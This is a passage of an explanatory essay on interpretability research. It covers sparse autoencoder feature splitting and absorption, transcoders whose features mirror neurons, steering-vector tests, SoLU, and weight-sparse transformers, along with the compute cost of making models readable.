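Even if the reconstruction error were zero, the features might not be the model's own. One reason for doubt is that they change with the number of features researchers ask for. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, a pattern they call feature splitting. The model was the same each time, so how many San Francisco features Claude has depends on the autoencoder used.

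Larger autoencoders can add new features as well as split existing ones. A group of earthquake features appeared in the two larger autoencoders but had no counterpart in the smallest. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares autoencoders with 768 to nearly 100,000 features on GPT-2 and also finds both kinds of change. Some features in the larger autoencoders are similar to those in smaller ones, and others are entirely new.

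The penalty causes a related problem called absorption. Suppose a model represents Paris as the sum of two directions at right angles, one for "capital city" and one for "Paris", each with strength 1. An autoencoder that uses both directions incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single direction halfway between them, with strength √2, reproduces the vector exactly and reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors a "Paris" feature that has absorbed the information about capitals. The "capital city" feature still fires on Rome and Madrid but not on Paris. A researcher who looked at the texts that activate it would call it a feature for capitals and would have no reason to suspect the exception.

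Splitting and absorption both make an inactive feature hard to interpret. If the "capital city" feature is off, the text may not mention a capital, or another feature may be active instead. This matters most for safety, where someone would like to conclude from an inactive "deception" feature that the model isn't being deceptive.

Even the largest of the three autoencoders lacked features for many of the model's concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it occurs in text. About 12 million of the 34 million features became active in a sample of ten million tokens. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature if it occurred slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need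 an autoencoder with about a billion working features.

Several broader features can identify a concept together, so a missing feature doesn't prove that the information is missing. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" are enough to specify New York City. Still, Templeton and colleagues thought that the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found, and that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than it took to train Claude.

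### Transcoder features that are neurons

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It is better suited to tracing circuits because each of its features reads from the residual stream and writes to it, as a neuron does. Arora and colleagues later found that circuits of neurons can be just as small, which weakens the case for using transcoders instead of neurons.

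Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its input and output vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron, treating a neuron's two poles separately. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% of the transcoder's features in the smallest model and 37.1% in the largest. Because they were active much more often than other features, they accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations.

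Neuron features also seem to be the part of a transcoder that best reflects the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing how small changes in input alter the output of the transcoder and of the real layer. In one Gemma model, the similarity between the two was about 0.3. It was equally high for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other features together.

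They then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 78% of these were neuron features. With a million features, more than 30 times as many, the number of matches rose only to about 22,000. That is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles, two for each of its 10,240 neurons. In one common type of transcoder, many of the remaining features had also stayed close to their random starting directions, which suggests that they are partly arbitrary.

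The match with neurons shows that neurons are good units for describing what an MLP layer computes, but not that each neuron has one meaning. The layer's output is a sum of its neurons' outputs, so copying the neurons that fire most is a natural way to imitate it, whether or not they have clear meanings. In the same study, neurons looked as coherent as transcoder features only at their strongest activations.

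Transcoders also provide some features that individual neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase, while the best neuron almost never did. This agrees with the earlier finding that "social security" is spread over several neurons. In another case, a Gemma model translating the Russian word for "red" used three neurons that each respond to several things. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into features that respond only to red. It is still uncertain whether the model itself uses anything like these features.

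This conflicts with the Claude 3 Sonnet result less than it might seem to, because neuron features are rare in early layers and become common only from about the middle of a model. Anthropic's autoencoder read the stream at the halfway point, where only the earlier layers had written to it. But the newer study weakens the case for judging these tools by reconstruction error. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a layer's strongest neurons and trained one matrix to correct the result, the layer's output was less accurate than a transcoder's, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with a transcoder. Some of what transcoders reconstruct accurately must therefore make little difference to the model's predictions.

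### Testing whether a concept is a direction

Autoencoders and transcoders both assume that a feature's strength is how far the activations extend along its direction, and that features present together add up. Hewitt's steering vectors are counterexamples to both assumptions. One vector causes four different behaviors at four strengths, and two others cause an unrelated behavior when added together.

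An effect that changes with strength is easy to build from neurons. Suppose a vector v is present with strength s and three neurons together compute

ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2)

The result is 0 at s = 0, 1 at s = 1, and 0 at s = 2 and above. These neurons respond only when the strength is near 1, and another three could respond only when it is near 2. An autoencoder would treat v as a single feature at every strength, so any one label for it would be wrong most of the time.

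Hewitt trained these vectors to be counterexamples, which invites the objection that they are unnatural. He replies that the usual alternatives have no better claim to be natural. Autoencoder directions also come from an optimization, and the average of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is a strange object too. Vectors trained by gradient descent also steer models better than these alternatives do. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. He accepts that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may really behave linearly.

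One possible test counts a vector as natural only if it appears in the model's activations, at similar strengths, when the model reads ordinary text. Researchers could check whether Hewitt's vectors pass. If they don't, the experiments don't show how the model's own features behave. But the test would also exclude steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, and many other steering experiments that researchers cite as evidence for linear features. The reply is therefore strongest against people who accept steering as evidence only when it supports the assumption.

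Ordinary steering vectors raise a similar doubt. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took vectors that steer a small Gemma model toward 950 concepts and broke them down into autoencoder features. If a vector for a concept works by adding that concept's feature, the feature should be among the vector's main components. For all four ways of making the vectors and all five layers tested, it was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, not significantly better than chance. The vectors may work in some other way, or the autoencoder's features may not be the ones the model uses. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it depends on the features having correct labels.

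### Encouraging clear neurons during training

Instead of decoding a finished model, developers can change what training produces. In 2022, an Anthropic team led by Nelson Elhage replaced the usual nonlinearity in MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. It multiplies each neuron's input by that input's share under the softmax function:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

For inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's activation is about 3.8 and the others stay at zero. For (1, 1, 1, 1), each neuron's activation is only 0.25. A pattern spread evenly over many neurons therefore shrinks, while one concentrated in a single neuron passes through almost unchanged. Training should therefore favor models that give important features their own neurons.

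Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, describe the result as a larger share of neurons that respond to a single concept, with no loss in performance. To keep that performance, the team had to add a normalization step after the new unit. The team suspected that this step let other features survive in a mixed form, because normalization can enlarge small activations again. Some neurons may have become clearer because the model moved the rest of its information to places that were even harder to read. Most current open models use gated neurons instead of this unit.

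### Models made mostly of zeros

OpenAI's more drastic approach limits the connections within the model during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages spreading a concept over many of them.

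The limit also removes most of the freedom to rotate the stream, so the stream's coordinates are no longer arbitrary. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the neuron that detects Italy reads the vector (1, 0), which needs one nonzero weight. After the rotation it reads (0.6, 0.8), which needs two. A limit of one nonzero input weight for that neuron therefore allows the original network but not the rotated one.

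To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at a chosen level when they fixed everything outside it at its average value. At any chosen level, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with a similar loss on Python code in general.

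The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, so the model can write the matching closing mark. The circuit has nine connections, but its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so even in a circuit this small, most of their connections do something else.

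Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting failures that nobody had looked for is better evidence for an explanation of a circuit than a low error score. The shared mistake also suggests that sparse and ordinary models sometimes solve a task in the same way.

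Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of this is an engineering problem, because current hardware is built for full matrices and many neurons in the sparse models stopped activating during training. But Gao and colleagues think such models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion.

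Even within these small models, the results are uneven. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and worked out each by hand in about a day. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread over neurons that also served other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that their models were still too narrow.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with small translators between their activations at each layer, and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark. When translated into the ordinary model, this change made it much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This method avoids deploying the sparse model, which needs more compute, but each translator is itself a kind of sparse autoencoder, so the same questions about reconstruction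 apply.

### Describing single weights

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore asked whether one description of a single weight could hold for all text. They set an MLP weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for recognizing such places. One rule might be that the current token is a number between 200 and 299.

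To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and that keeping it only where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.0002. The rule then accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply, which should recover almost none of the effect. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, the reverse test recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens.

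| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense), varied text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures cover only nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on short stories, because they have the same architecture. The sparse one has about six times as many weights with a reliable rule. In Pythia, 12% of the weights seemed to have an explanation on the text used to write the rules, but almost none of those explanations held up reliably.

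Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. The low figures for dense models are also hard to interpret, because hardly any single weight in those models has a measurable effect. The test may mainly show that a single weight is too small a unit to analyze in dense models. A group of weights, or a whole neuron, could still have a clear function.

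### What the cost of readability implies

Developers have a fixed budget and want the best predictions it can buy. If readable circuits take 100 times the compute, spending the same money on an ordinary model gives a much lower loss. Developers may therefore choose the less readable model, even though the next-token loss doesn't favor it over a readable one that predicts equally well.

Next-token training also puts some direct pressure against readability. Gao and colleagues found that allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size raised its loss, and they had to reset weights to zero after every step because training kept making them nonzero. But when they made the model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both its predictions and its readability improved. How much prediction and readability conflict therefore depends on how large a model and how much compute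 a developer can afford.

The overhead factor of 100 to 1,000 is specific to one method, on current hardware, in small models. SoLU added much less overhead, though it also achieved less. In Cammarata's retrained image models, a change of architecture made the last layer's neurons readable without making the model any larger. If the recent findings about strong activations hold up, ordinary training already produces many readable neurons.

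Nobody has a formula for readability that could go into a loss function, so all of these methods reward something else, usually sparsity, in the hope that readability follows, but it doesn't always. When Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty for their autoencoders, every proxy they used for quality improved, but the features became harder to interpret, and they couldn't explain why.
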